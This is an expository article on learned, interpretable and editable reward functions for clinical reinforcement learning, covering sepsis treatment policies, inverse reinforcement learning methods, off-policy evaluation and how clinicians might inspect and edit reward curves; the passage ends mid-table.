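# Interpretable and Editable Learned Reward Functions in Clinical Decision-Making Agents

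## Rewards in treatment-recommending systems and the limits of testing them

Some medical software recommends treatment step by step, such as a dose now and another a few hours later, based on how the patient has responded so far. Researchers usually build such software with reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program searches for the sequence of actions with the highest total score. That total is the sum of numbers set by a reward function, which assigns one to each condition the patient may be in, or to each combination of condition and treatment.

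A person can write the reward formula, or a computer can learn it by fitting it to clinicians' past decisions or to their judgements about which patient's course went better. Either way, the formula defines the program's entire goal. If it has no term for kidney damage, a treatment plan that damages the kidneys loses no points for it. This is the reason to want learned rewards that clinicians can read and correct, though there are other ways to get a good reward and other parts of the system where clinicians could be given control.

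Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, lists mechanical ventilation, chronic disease, mobile health and hospital resource allocation among the areas where researchers have applied reinforcement learning. Sepsis is the field's recurring test case because its treatment is sequential, the stakes are high and large sets of records exist.

### Fluids and vasopressors in sepsis

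Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's abnormal response to an infection. Blood pressure often drops, and the organs receive too little blood. Besides antibiotics, patients may need circulatory support, mainly intravenous fluids, which maintain blood volume, and vasopressors, which raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. In septic shock, fluids alone no longer maintain blood pressure. Over 40% of patients with septic shock die in hospital, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, a paper on accountability and safety. Clinicians traditionally aim for a mean arterial pressure above 65 mmHg, give fluid until it brings no further improvement (usually at least 30 mL per kilogram of body weight), and start vasopressors if the shock persists.

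Clinicians still dispute both the target and the balance between the two treatments. Fluid that helps a patient at first may cause harm days later. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, a study of how doctors reason about sepsis, explains that too much fluid may injure organs, so that doctors later have to remove it with diuretics.

### States, actions and returns

Reinforcement learning requires the treatment problem to be expressed as states and actions. The *state* is the patient's recorded condition at one moment, including measurements such as blood pressure, heart rate and laboratory values, as well as details such as age. The *action* is the treatment over the next interval, such as a volume of fluid and a dose of vasopressor. A *policy* is a rule that assigns a treatment, or probabilities of several treatments, to every state. A *trajectory* is one patient's recorded sequence of states and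 treatments.

After each step the reward function yields a number, r. The *return* G is the sum of these numbers over the patient's course:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γⁿrₙ

The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. A reward three steps away keeps 12.5% of its weight at γ = 0.5 and 97% at γ = 0.99. The *value* of a policy is the average return it would produce, and training is the search for a policy with the highest value.

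The mathematics doesn't specify what the reward r should be. In chess, the rules supply it by defining a win. Basu, Romero-Soriano and Precup argue in *Reward the Reward Designer* that healthcare has no such natural signal, that people have to design and validate one, and that this work is the bottleneck for the whole effort.

### The AI Clinician

The best-known attempt at the sepsis problem is *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018), which used 17,083 admissions to the intensive care units of a Boston teaching hospital. The team divided each patient's record into four-hour blocks, up to 72 hours, and described each block by 48 variables. A clustering algorithm sorted the blocks into 750 groups of similar patients, which served as the states. Five levels of fluid combined with five levels of vasopressor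 gave 25 possible actions. The team estimated transition probabilities by counting how often patients in one state moved to another after a given treatment, then used these probabilities to compute the policy with the highest value. They left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times, which limited the program to treatments that clinicians had used with some frequency.

The reward was +100 at the end of the trajectory if the patient was alive after 90 days, −100 if not, and zero at every earlier step. With γ = 0.99, a death after four steps counts as about −96 at the outset and a death after eighteen steps as about −83, so whether the patient dies matters much more than when.

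The team then estimated how the policy would have performed on 79,073 admissions from 128 other American hospitals, using death in hospital as the outcome because 90-day survival was missing. They estimated a value of 84.5 for the program's policy and 56.9 for the clinicians' own. On average, the program recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the clinicians had given. Patients had received vasopressors 17% of the time and would have received them 30% of the time under the program's recommendations.

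Critics first challenged the evaluation. According to *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control* (2026), a paper on chronic disease, a 2019 analysis by Jeter and colleagues found that the policy changed with how patients were grouped into states, and that part of its apparent superiority came from the evaluation procedure. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues objected in a reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), that Jeter's group had used its own model and a far smaller, selected set of patients.

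The reward reflects drug side effects, the quality of recovery and harm during treatment only through their effect on the chance of dying. Two patients who are both alive on day 90 earn the same +100, even if one left intensive care after four days with healthy kidneys and the other took on too much fluid, needed dialysis for weeks and went home unable to climb the stairs. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021) makes the same criticism about length of stay and cost.

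Learning is also difficult because a single number at the end has to account for a dozen or more decisions. A robust patient may survive poor treatment, and a very sick one may die despite good treatment. Training a program on such cases can lead to what *medR* (2026), a paper on designing clinical rewards, calls "superstitious learning".

Komorowski's team chose survival as the reward deliberately, and for good reasons. Jeter and colleagues had wanted the reward to account for low blood pressure in the short term. Komorowski's team replied in 2019 that randomised trials had found no difference in deaths between different blood pressure targets, and that in other trials treatments aimed at better blood pressure, urine output or oxygenation had led to worse survival. They added that experienced clinicians often warn their juniors against "making the numbers look good". A reward based on survival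 alone does not penalise any harm short of death, but each extra term brings in a belief about physiology that may be false. *Beyond Prediction* (Perera, Habib and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual compromise, which combines short-term rewards from severity scores with long-term rewards for survival or recovery. Someone then has to decide how to weight the two.

### Where a reward comes from

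Most clinical rewards so far, including the AI Clinician's, have been designed by hand. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (Weng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a more elaborate one for ventilator settings, taken from earlier work. The program earns points when the patient's blood oxygen saturation rises, but only if the saturation is below 95% both before and after the step, so it gains nothing by pushing oxygen higher than the patient needs. Two fixed penalties discourage aggressive settings. One applies when each breath delivers a large volume for the patient's size, and the other when the air contains 60% oxygen or more. The full reward fits on two lines, and a doctor can dispute any part of it.

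Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the decisions clinicians made, assumes they were pursuing some reward more or less well, and looks for a reward formula under which those decisions would have been good. Riachi and colleagues describe how Yu and colleagues (2019) inferred a reward for decisions about taking patients off the ventilator. Its seven weights set the trade-off between stable vital signs, hours on the machine and successful or failed removal of the breathing tube. For sepsis, *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* (Yu and Huang, 2023) combined the inverse method with a small decision tree and drew on the main factors in mortality and the indicators in treatment guidelines.

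In preference-based reward learning, a clinician compares two trajectories and picks the better one. After many such judgements, a computer fits a reward function under which the preferred trajectories tend to have the higher return. The clinician does not have to put a number on a day of dialysis, but Zhao observes that the method still involves value judgements, because someone has to choose whose comparisons count and which outcomes the evaluators see.

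In practice, a reward function can combine these sources. Yu and colleagues learned the seven weights in the ventilator reward from the records, but they had already chosen the number of weights and what each would multiply.

### Reading a reward and editing one

An *interpretable* reward lets a clinician see how each variable changes the score. It may consist of a few weights, some curves, a short list of rules, or a small tree. By contrast, a *black-box* reward model is a neural network with thousands or millions of parameters, none of which means anything by itself. An *editable* reward lets an expert change one identified part directly and know what else in the formula stays the same.

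Interpretability and editability are separate properties, though people tend to discuss them together. A sepsis reward might have ten visible weights that the software refits whenever a clinician submits a correction. The clinician can read the weights before and after, but nobody can change one part of the reward alone. A correction about urine output may also shift the weight on creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, because the two tend to move together in the records. Another reward might combine a neural network that scores the patient's state with a separate term that subtracts 20 points when the patient has received more than a set volume of fluid in a day. A clinician can change the limit or the 20 points and be certain that the network stays the same. The clinician still can't tell how the network uses blood pressure, so this reward has an editable part but is not interpretable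 as a whole.

Even a clean edit to the reward guarantees only how the formula changes. The computer must then work out a new policy (*replanning*), which may alter doses even for patients whose own scores the edit did not change, because their treatment can lead to states whose scores the edit raised or lowered.

### Why researchers cannot simply try the policy

A program can learn a board game by playing badly a million times without harming anyone, but Riachi and colleagues note that it is infeasible or even unethical to test a policy by letting it treat patients in septic shock. Researchers therefore use offline reinforcement learning, in which the program learns from a fixed set of past records and does not try out treatments itself. The records reflect the *behaviour policy*, which is how clinicians at that hospital treated patients during the period the records cover.

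The later history of the AI Clinician shows how slowly a policy can move toward clinical use. Its makers wrote in 2019 that it was "nowhere near ready" as a medical device. Imperial College London's *Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision support system* is the protocol for an observational study in four intensive care units of two NHS trusts. According to the registry text on MedPath, the software was to run first in "shadow mode", with its suggestions hidden from the doctors on duty, and to show them only in a second stage. In a follow-up study, also on MedPath, doctors judge whether a suggested dose seems appropriate, too high or too low, and say whether they would step in if a machine were about to give it. The program does not treat patients on its own at any of these stages. *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, a 2026 review of sepsis therapy,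 still calls for prospective evaluation before any policy of this type is deployed.

Trials are possible, and Zhao's "evidence ladder" includes them, but they come late, are slow, and can test only a handful of candidates. A team deciding whether the fluid penalty should be 20 points or 30 will not get a randomised trial for each.

### Scoring a policy with its own reward

So the verdict on a new policy usually comes from *off-policy evaluation*, which estimates from past records the return that a different policy would have obtained. In its simplest version it takes each recorded patient i, computes the return Gᵢ, and multiplies it by a weight wᵢ. The weight is large if the new policy would probably have chosen the treatments this patient received, and small if not. The average over all N patients is the estimate:

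estimated value = (1/N) × (w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + … + w_N G_N)

Most of the literature on the method deals with its statistical problems, which come from the weights. A wrong reward affects the return G, which researchers normally compute with the same reward function they used to train the policy. Weng and colleagues, for example, used four evaluation methods but kept the reward fixed, which was sensible for comparing ways of summarising clinical notes. However, even perfect agreement among methods that share a reward is not evidence that the reward is right.

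The point holds even with unlimited data. The reward in use can be written as r = r* + e, where r* is the reward the clinicians would endorse on full reflection and e is the error. Because returns are sums of rewards, a policy's value under r is its value under r* plus its value under e. Training increases this total regardless of which term the gain comes from, and even a flawless evaluation under r measures only the total and cannot separate the two terms.

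In a hypothetical group of 100 sepsis patients, 80 survive and 5 need dialysis under current treatment, while 81 survive and 15 need dialysis under a new policy. With a reward of +100 for survival, −100 for death and no discounting, current treatment averages 60 points per patient and the new policy 62, so the evaluation correctly reports an improvement. If the reward also subtracts 30 points for each patient on dialysis, current treatment averages 58.5 and the new policy 57.5, so the new policy is now worse. The size of the penalty is open to dispute, but an evaluation that uses the original reward doesn't account for dialysis at all.

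In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) used 44,894 admissions from a Korean stroke registry to test whether a learned policy would choose better drugs to prevent new clots than physicians had. The standard reward depended mainly on the patient's disability after three months, on a scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). Off-policy evaluation estimated an advantage of 0.0069 for the learned policy, which was just significant (p = 0.048) but small, since one step on the disability scale is worth about 0.17. Rhee then added a penalty for early neurological deterioration, which a clinician might well suggest, and the advantage rose to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). The result also passed a standard check for *confounders*, factors (often unrecorded) that influence both the choice of treatment and the outcome.

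Rhee then changed the reward. A separate model predicted each patient's disability from information available before treatment, and the new reward counted only the difference between the actual and predicted outcomes. The advantage fell to 0.0033 (p = 0.132), and to 0.0025 (p = 0.291) when the deterioration penalty was corrected in the same way. Rhee interprets this as evidence that the original reward largely reflected how ill patients were when they arrived, and that the evaluation credited the policy for this difference. The correction may also remove part of the real treatment effect, but Rhee estimates that part at about a quarter, which is too little to explain the drop.

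This is strong evidence that a good score on the training reward can mislead, but the problem was not purely a wrong reward. Subtracting a prediction that depends only on the patient's condition at admission lowers every policy's true value by the same amount, so a perfect evaluation would have shown no change in the gap between two policies. The gap did change, which suggests that the flaw lay in combining this reward with imperfect estimation from confounded records. The study also covers only one registry. It does establish that the usual report, with its p-value and its check for confounders, did not reveal the problem, which came to light when Rhee altered the formula.

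In a game, a faulty reward tends to be easy to spot by watching the program play. Riachi and colleagues recall a program that earned points for hitting targets along a racetrack. It learned to circle in one spot, where the targets kept reappearing, and never finished the race. Anyone watching could see that something was wrong, whatever the score. A sepsis policy trained on records can't be checked this way. The records show what happened to patients under the treatments their doctors chose, so they don't show what would have happened under the new policy.

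Somebody therefore has to look for the error, for example in the formula and the rules around it. The University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* (2022) recounts that a safety review of the AI Clinician found nothing in the system to rule out obviously dangerous doses, and that the team later added penalties for them. The error can also show up in the recommendations. In 2017, Raghu and colleagues trained a sepsis policy on a seemingly reasonable reward that penalised high and rising organ-failure scores. The policy recommended gentler treatment for the sickest patients, and it took someone with clinical sense to notice that this was odd. Riachi and colleagues relay the likely explanation. In the records, severe cases nearly always had both aggressive treatment and high organ-failure scores, so aggressive treatment was associated with low reward, and there were no untreated severe cases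 to show that the alternative was worse.

The remaining option is to test the policy against an outcome that the reward leaves out. *medR* rewards stabilising the patient's physiology and uses mortality as an independent check on the resulting policy. This avoids judging the policy by the same reward it was trained on, but it can detect only errors that affect mortality, and the recorded deaths still occurred under clinicians' treatment decisions rather than the policy's.

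Some researchers want learned rewards that clinicians can read and change, so that a doctor can find and correct errors in the formula. Others prefer flexible black-box rewards, because a simple formula may miss much of what clinicians care about and being readable doesn't make it correct. A third group would put clinical control outside the learned reward, in fixed dose limits, separate constraints or the doctor's power to refuse a recommendation. Zhao leans toward this third view for the gravest harms, because enough reward elsewhere can outweigh even a large penalty.

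## The case for interpretable rewards learned from treatment records

An intensive care doctor who starts a vasopressor will usually say the aim is to raise the patient's blood pressure, but the doctor is also keeping the dose low enough to avoid shock caused by the drug itself. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez use this example in *Interpretable Batch IRL to Extract Clinician Goals in ICU Hypotension Management* to argue that people cannot list all their goals. People leave out whatever seems too obvious to mention, such as the fact that a better blood pressure is worth little if the patient then dies in intensive care.

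However, hospital records contain the doses. If doctors regularly give less than the dose that would raise blood pressure fastest, this is evidence that they have a second goal, even if nobody has stated it.

Researchers who favour learned rewards over programs that copy doctors' decisions want the reasons behind those decisions. Chang, Adam and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting Expert's Goals by What-if Interpretable Modeling*, argue that a rule such as "give a vasopressor when the pressure is low" transfers badly to a hospital with different treatments, whereas the goal of keeping the pressure above 65 mmHg still applies. Bica, Hüyük and colleagues (2020), in *Learning "What-if" Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, value the reward as a description of practice. It could show that some doctors treat a disease more aggressively than others, and this information, combined with patients'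 outcomes, could inform guidelines.

Inferred goals can be wrong, so these researchers want them in a form that doctors can read. A doctor can then recognise a goal that everyone forgot to state, or reject one that no doctor holds. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez offer their learned reward as a starting point for clinicians and rely on human inspection to catch anything that makes no sense. Zhao similarly asks that rewards learned from preferences or language be traceable from what people said they wanted, to a term in the formula, to the program's behaviour.

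### Inferring a reward from a fixed dataset

Inverse reinforcement learning begins with a choice of features, the quantities the reward may depend on, such as hours of low blood pressure or hours of fluid overload. In the simplest version the reward is a weighted sum of these features, and the program searches for the weights:

1. It adds up each feature over every recorded patient's course, with later hours discounted, and averages the totals. These averages describe what the clinicians' treatment led to.
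2. It picks random weights and computes the policy with the highest return under them.
3. It estimates the average totals which that policy would produce.
4. It changes the weights so that the clinicians' totals score better than the policy's, and returns to step 2. It stops when the two sets of totals are close.

Suppose the clinicians' patients average 3 hours of low blood pressure and 2 hours of fluid overload, while the program's first policy would produce 6 hours and 3 hours. The clinicians did better by 3 hours on blood pressure and 1 hour on overload, so the next reward penalises an hour of low blood pressure three times as heavily as an hour of overload. The next policy will then do more to prevent low blood pressure.

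Real clinicians are less consistent than this procedure supposes, so other versions treat their decisions as noisy. They assume that the probability of choosing treatment *a* in state *s* grows with its long-term value Q(s, a), which is the expected return from giving that treatment now and treating as well as possible afterwards:

P(a | s) = e^(αQ(s, a)) / (the same expression summed over all available treatments)

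The number α sets how consistent the clinicians are assumed to be. With α = 1, a treatment worth one point more than another is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen. The program looks for the reward that makes the recorded decisions most probable. A Bayesian version starts with a prior, a set of initial probabilities for different rewards, and updates those probabilities using the decisions.

All of these methods assume that the clinicians mostly chose well. In *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*, Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues (2024) relax this assumption by running the inference twice and, between runs, removing patients whose treatment deviated strongly from what other doctors did. They found that the benefit varied by disease and demographic group. Such a filter will also remove patients whose doctor was right when the others were wrong. The methods also assume that the records contain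 what the doctors saw. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) warn that a missing measurement can make a good decision look like a mistake and distort the learned reward. Even with complete records, many different rewards can fit the same decisions.

Step 3 is the hardest part in medicine, because researchers cannot simply try the candidate policy on patients. The program must instead estimate how patients would have responded to treatments they did not receive, usually with a *transition model* that predicts a patient's next state from the current state and the treatment. Bica et al. and Chang et al. make the three standard assumptions for such estimates, which are that the recorded outcome is the true result of the treatment given, that every treatment had some chance of being chosen at every step, and that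 there are no unrecorded confounders.

### Weights for ventilation and sedation

In *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019) studied when doctors take patients off a ventilator and how much sedative they give in the meantime. From MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, they selected 707 admissions of adults who spent at least 24 hours on a ventilator, received the sedative propofol and were later successfully discharged from hospital. They divided the records into ten-minute steps, each with 13 variables. At every step, the program could set the ventilator on or off and choose one of four propofol levels, giving eight combinations in all.

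The form of the reward came from earlier work and from extubation guidelines at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania. Its seven terms cover vital signs inside a safe range, sudden changes in those signs, removal of the ventilator, staying off it, removal while oxygen readings are still poor, time on the ventilator, and going back on it. Each term has a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to 1.

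The team first tried to match feature totals as in the four steps above, but the procedure never converged. They blamed features linked to length of stay and number of intubations, which depend on the patient's circumstances, bed shortages and doctors' individual habits as well as the quality of the decisions. The Bayesian version converged, giving the largest weights to time on the ventilator (0.28) and vital signs within range (0.26), and the smallest to going back on the ventilator (0.02).

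On 141 test admissions, the resulting policy chose the same combination as the doctors 53.9% of the time, and a policy trained with seven equal weights did so 53.5% of the time. The two sets of weights imply quite different priorities, but a difference of 0.4 percentage points gives almost no reason to prefer either. Policies trained with three random sets of weights matched the doctors only 14.1% to 23.5% of the time, even though one of those sets was closer to equal weights than the learned set was. Zhao proposes that researchers should conclude they have a specification problem when small changes in a reward lead to qualitatively different policies, and these results look like an example.

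Agreement was also highest where care had gone less well. The policy matched 63.4% of the sedative doses for patients who needed intubation more than once, compared with 44.5% for patients who came off the ventilator successfully at the first attempt, whose treatment Yu and colleagues count as expert.

The reward is only a few lines long, so a reader can check it against the paper's description, and one term doesn't match. The paper describes the sixth weight as the penalty for each additional hour on the ventilator, but the printed formula adds this term to the reward. This may be a misprint. But if the program used the formula as printed, the largest of the seven learned weights rewarded keeping patients on the ventilator, and the paper's interpretation of the doctors' priorities is backwards on that point. The three policies that matched the ventilation decisions badly all had low sixth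 weights (0.04 to 0.10), and the two that matched almost perfectly had higher ones (0.14 and 0.28). A bonus for staying on the ventilator would fit that pattern if patients were on it for most of the recorded steps, although the other weights differed too.

### Telling clinicians' decisions from the program's

The hypotension studies use a different approach, from Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. It trains two models against each other. A policy produces treatment decisions, and a classifier called the *discriminator* receives a mixture of the clinicians' decisions and the policy's. For each one it estimates the probability D that a clinician made it:

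D = e^f / (e^f + π(a | s))

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the current policy would choose this treatment in this state, and f is a learned score. If the policy would choose the treatment 20% of the time and e^f is 0.6, then D is 0.6/0.8, or 75%. The discriminator learns to raise f for decisions that clinicians make more often than the policy does. The policy then trains on the reward log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π(a | s), so it learns to make the decisions that now score well. Training alternates between the two models until the discriminator does no better than chance.

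At that point the score f reproduces the clinicians' behaviour, but it mixes their goals with the consequences of treatment. It might give points for starting a vasopressor merely because the pressure tends to rise two hours later, and it would go on giving them in a hospital where the drug worked differently. Fu and colleagues therefore split the score into two parts, where s is the present state and s′ the next one:

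f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The *reward term* g estimates what the clinicians wanted. The *shaping term*, γh(s′) − h(s), rewards moving to a promising state and penalizes leaving it. Over a patient's whole course, the intermediate values of h cancel out, leaving only the first and last. The first is the same whatever treatment follows, so if h is zero once the course has ended, the shaping term cannot change which policy is best. The shaping term can therefore capture what the program has learned about consequences, leaving g to represent the goals.

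Fu and colleagues proved that g recovers the true reward, up to a constant, if that reward depends only on the state and an action taken in a given state always has the same result. Patients can respond differently to the same treatment, so the proof only loosely supports the clinical versions. Researchers can give g any form they like, such as a tree or a set of curves, which is more useful for interpretability than the proof.

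### A reward made of ranges

Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez applied this method to patient records. The original version runs each new policy in its environment. Their program instead predicted a patient's next state by finding the most similar recorded patients who had received the same treatment and using one of their next states, so every predicted state was one that a real patient had been in. They also began with a policy trained to imitate the doctors, because predictions are least reliable for treatments that the doctors rarely gave.

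The data covered 16,502 MIMIC-III patients in half-hour steps, with 25 possible actions combining five levels of vasopressor and five of fluid. In interviews, intensive care doctors tended to think in ranges, for example of a blood pressure as acceptable or worrying, so the reward divided each variable into low, medium and high and assigned a score to every combination. The program learned both the boundaries and the scores. Five variables chosen with clinicians (mean blood pressure, heart rate, urine output, creatinine and lactate) gave 3⁵ = 243 combinations. A penalty on non-zero scores pushed most of them towards zero and left about 73 for a person to read.

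The initial imitation policy matched 73.69% of the doctors' actions on held-out patients. After training with a neural network as the reward, the policy matched 71.08%, and after training with the readable reward, it matched 64.43%. Most errors were off by one dose level, and the worst mismatches were at high doses. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez suspect that five variables were too few to explain how doctors treat the most extreme cases.

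A practising intensivist then reviewed the readable reward. He confirmed that high blood pressure and high urine output deserved high scores, and the boundary for low urine output matched the one he used. The lower boundary for blood pressure, around 47 mmHg, was below what he expected, but it made sense to him as a level to avoid, since a doctor might act at 55 to keep the patient from reaching 47. He was less convinced by the middle of the scale, where the reward sometimes scored a bad creatinine value as worse than a bad blood pressure, although fluids and vasopressors can do little about creatinine. The order of the scores in the middle also changed between training runs, while the combinations at the top and bottom stayed much the same.

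The doctor recognised some goals and doubted others, as supporters of readable rewards hope doctors will. The evidence is limited, because it comes from one doctor who saw one reward and had no misleading version to compare it with. He also found a reason for the surprising boundary of 47, which may have reflected insight or a willingness to justify what he was shown.

### Scoring predicted outcomes

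A reward on the present state leaves out something important about treatment decisions. Doctors choose a drug for what it will do over the next few hours. Bica and colleagues therefore attached the reward to predicted outcomes, or answers to the question of what would happen if the patient received this treatment. They call the method counterfactual inverse reinforcement learning. For a cancer patient the reward might be

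R = w₁ × (predicted tumour volume) + w₂ × (predicted side effects)

with both quantities on a scale from 0 to 1 and both weights negative, because less of each is better. Suppose that treatment would leave the patient with a tumour at 0.4 and side effects at 0.5, against 0.6 and 0.2 without it. A doctor with weights of −0.7 and −0.3 scores treatment at −0.43 and no treatment at −0.48, and so treats, at least if only the next step counts. With the weights reversed the scores are −0.47 and −0.32, and the doctor waits. The two doctors agree on every fact about the patient and differ only in how much they mind side effects.

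The predictions use the patient's history and correct for the tendency of sicker patients to receive more treatment. The weights describe how the doctors behave in effect, and Bica and colleagues don't claim that doctors compute such sums.

The team tested whether the method recovers the right weights by simulating 10,000 patients treated by an artificial doctor with weights of −0.3 and −0.7. Over ten runs, their method came closest to these values. A version without the correction for sicker patients recovered the right trade-off, but its results varied much more between runs. A version that did not use the patient's history failed to recover the weights.

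The experiment on real data used 6,631 MIMIC-III patients who had received antibiotics. The learned policy matched 83.4% of the doctors' decisions, compared with 75.3% for the best version of an earlier method whose reward was based on a neural network's internal features. The largest weights in the learned reward were for lower temperature, then lower white blood cell count. Both are signs that an infection is resolving, and doctors use them to decide about antibiotics.

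This is a plausible result, but a single weight per variable can't represent a normal range. If a fall in temperature from 40 °C to 38 °C earns points, so does a fall from 36 °C to 34 °C, which would be dangerous. Bica and colleagues acknowledged this limitation and suggested that experts could supply nonlinear functions of the outcomes.

### Additive curves

Chang and colleagues let the program learn the curves. Their method, CAIRL (for counterfactual adversarial inverse reinforcement learning), combines predicted outcomes with a discriminator and uses a generalized additive model (GAM) as the reward. A GAM adds up one separate curve per variable:

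r(s′) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_D(x_D)

Here x₁ to x_D are the measurements in the patient's predicted next state s′, and each f is a *shape curve*. A reader can plot the curve for lactate and see what any lactate value adds to the score, whatever the other measurements are. A linear reward is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. The additive form cannot express combinations, such as a heart rate that is worrying only when the blood pressure is low.

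The training follows the pattern of Fu and colleagues. The discriminator computes

log(D / (1 − D)) = r(s′) + h(s′) − h(s) − log π(a | s)

and the additive reward r takes the place of g. The next state comes from a neural network that the team trained on the records, with weights to correct for the way doctors select patients for treatment. Suppose doctors give a vasopressor in 20% of all intervals but in 80% of those with very low pressure. A treated low-pressure interval then receives a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and an untreated one 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the rare untreated cases count for more. Since errors grow when a model predicts many steps ahead, the program predicted only one step at a time from real records, and used the recorded next state whenever its own choice agreed with the doctor's.

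The team first tried the method on a sepsis simulator with 1,440 possible patient states and eight treatment combinations. They wrote a true reward, computed the best policy for it and gave the learning programs 5,000 trajectories from that policy. In one version the true reward was additive, with a preferred middle range for several variables. Glucose, for example, scored 0 at its middle level, −0.4 one level away on either side and −0.8 at the extremes. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best policy had an average return of −0.883. CAIRL averaged −0.894 with additive curves, −0.947 with a neural network and −6.449 with straight lines. Bica and colleagues' method, also linear, averaged −7.637. Only additive CAIRL found the correct shape for glucose.

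The additive method had two advantages in this test that it would not have in a hospital. The true reward was itself additive, and the program received the simulator's exact rules instead of an estimated transition model. In another version of the test, where the true reward was linear, all the methods did about equally well at the same discount factor, with returns from 1.629 to 1.698, compared with 1.708 for the true best policy.

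At a discount factor of 0.5, linear CAIRL learned a glucose slope in the wrong direction, even though the true reward was a set of straight lines. It still earned a return of 0.343, compared with 0.345 for the true best policy. A program can therefore learn the opposite of a true goal and still treat simulated patients nearly optimally, as long as the mistake rarely affects its choices.

### Equal accuracy with different goals

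The team then studied treatment for low blood pressure in 9,404 intensive care stays from MIMIC-III. They divided up to 72 hours of each stay into two-hour steps and gave the program four levels each of fluid and vasopressor. The reward could use 29 measurements that change over time, compared with five in Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez's reward of ranges.

Additive CAIRL matched 74.7% of the doctors' actions and linear CAIRL 74.8%, each with a margin of less than half a point. All the other methods in the comparison, including plain imitation, scored between 72.0% and 74.4%. On this measure nobody could tell the two rewards apart, but they disagreed about what doctors want for their patients:

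| Measurement | Clinical expectation | Additive curve | Linear reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean arterial pressure | About 65 to 100 mmHg | Rises above 65, falls after 100 | Rises slightly |
| Lactate | Below 2 | Drops sharply above 2 | Higher is better |
| Consciousness (Glasgow Coma Scale) | Higher is better | Rises steadily | Lower is better |
| Urine output | Low output suggests kidney disease | Much lower below 50 | Less urine is better |
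| Body temperature | 36 to 38 °C | Highest in this range | Higher is better |
| Systolic pressure | About 90 to 180 mmHg | Low at low pressures, still high near 200 | Lower is better |
| Oxygen pressure in the blood | About 75 to 100 mmHg | Drops above 100, but high below 80 | Higher is better |
| Heart rate | About 40 to 100 beats per minute | Slower is better, even at 20 | Slower is better |

A linear reward that scores deeper coma and lower urine output as better cannot reflect what doctors treating low blood pressure want. Chang and colleagues suspect that when the linear model cannot fit a curved relationship for one measurement, it compensates by reversing the signs of the weights on correlated measurements.

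The linear policy gave fluids but no vasopressors, while the additive policy gave both, more often and at higher doses than the doctors had. The team suggests that the higher doses may have been needed to affect the predicted next state.

Equal accuracy was possible because the measure depends on much more than the reward. Early in training, a constraint kept the policy close to an imitation of the doctors, and without it the additive version's match fell from 74.7% to 12.9%. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that a policy can owe its good match to this constraint, or to stopping the training at the right moment. The match also covers only situations that the doctors' treatment led to, so it doesn't show what a policy would do in situations that its own decisions led to.

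This is the best evidence for readable rewards. The two versions scored the same on the usual test, but anyone with basic medical knowledge could see from the formulas that one was absurd. If both rewards had been neural networks with the same scores, a researcher could not have chosen between them this way. However, readability does not guarantee a sensible reward, since the absurd one was simpler and arguably more readable.

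It also does not show that the additive curves are what the doctors wanted. Chang and colleagues judged most of the curves themselves, against normal ranges from sources such as the Mayo Clinic, Healthline and Wikipedia. For mean pressure and lactate, they also used a reward that clinicians had designed for an earlier study. One of the ranges is doubtful because it counts a potassium level of 2.5 as normal, although doctors usually put the lower limit near 3.5. A curve can also agree with a textbook for reasons unrelated to the treatment decision. The additive reward penalises bilirubin above the textbook threshold of 1.2, a sign of liver trouble, but doctors do not give fluids and vasopressors to bring bilirubin down within two hours. The intensivist who reviewed the earlier reward made the same objection about creatinine.

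### Errors in the additive curves

The additive reward also had mistakes, several of which Chang and colleagues point out. It gave a high score to a systolic pressure of around 200 mmHg, which is dangerously high. They attribute this to the kind of GAM they used, which builds its curves from many small decision trees. Such a curve tends to stay flat beyond its last step, so the reward rose with pressure and did not come down again. The reward also gave a high score to blood oxygen below 80, where the patient may be getting too little, and they consider this another artefact. It favoured slower heart rates all the way down to 20 beats per minute, at which a patient would be close to collapse.

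Doctors would not have aimed for any of these values. But the records mostly show them treating patients whose blood pressure was too low, so the data provide little evidence of how bad it is to raise it too far. A program trained to maximise the reward could raise it further than the doctors ever did without losing any reward on the systolic curve.

The other curves may limit the effect of this error. A systolic pressure of 200 usually comes with a mean pressure well above 100, where the curve for mean pressure falls. Because the reward is a sum, the total depends on which contribution is larger, and a doctor who reads one curve at a time could overestimate the danger or miss it. But the error is at the right-hand end of a single curve, so a clinician could lower that end by hand without changing the other 28.

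## How clinicians could inspect and edit a learned reward

Lowering one end of a curve is among the simplest changes a clinician could make to a learned reward. Which other changes are possible depends on the reward's form:

| Form of reward | Edit | Example | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Change a weight | Double the penalty for each hour of low blood pressure | The other weights |
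| Curves | Flatten, raise or smooth a stretch | Lower the score for systolic pressures above 180 | The rest of the curve and all other curves |
| Curves | Force a curve to rise or fall throughout | Make the score fall steadily as lactate rises | All other curves |
| Tree | Change the score of a leaf | Lower the score for normal pressure with high lactate | The scores of all other leaves |
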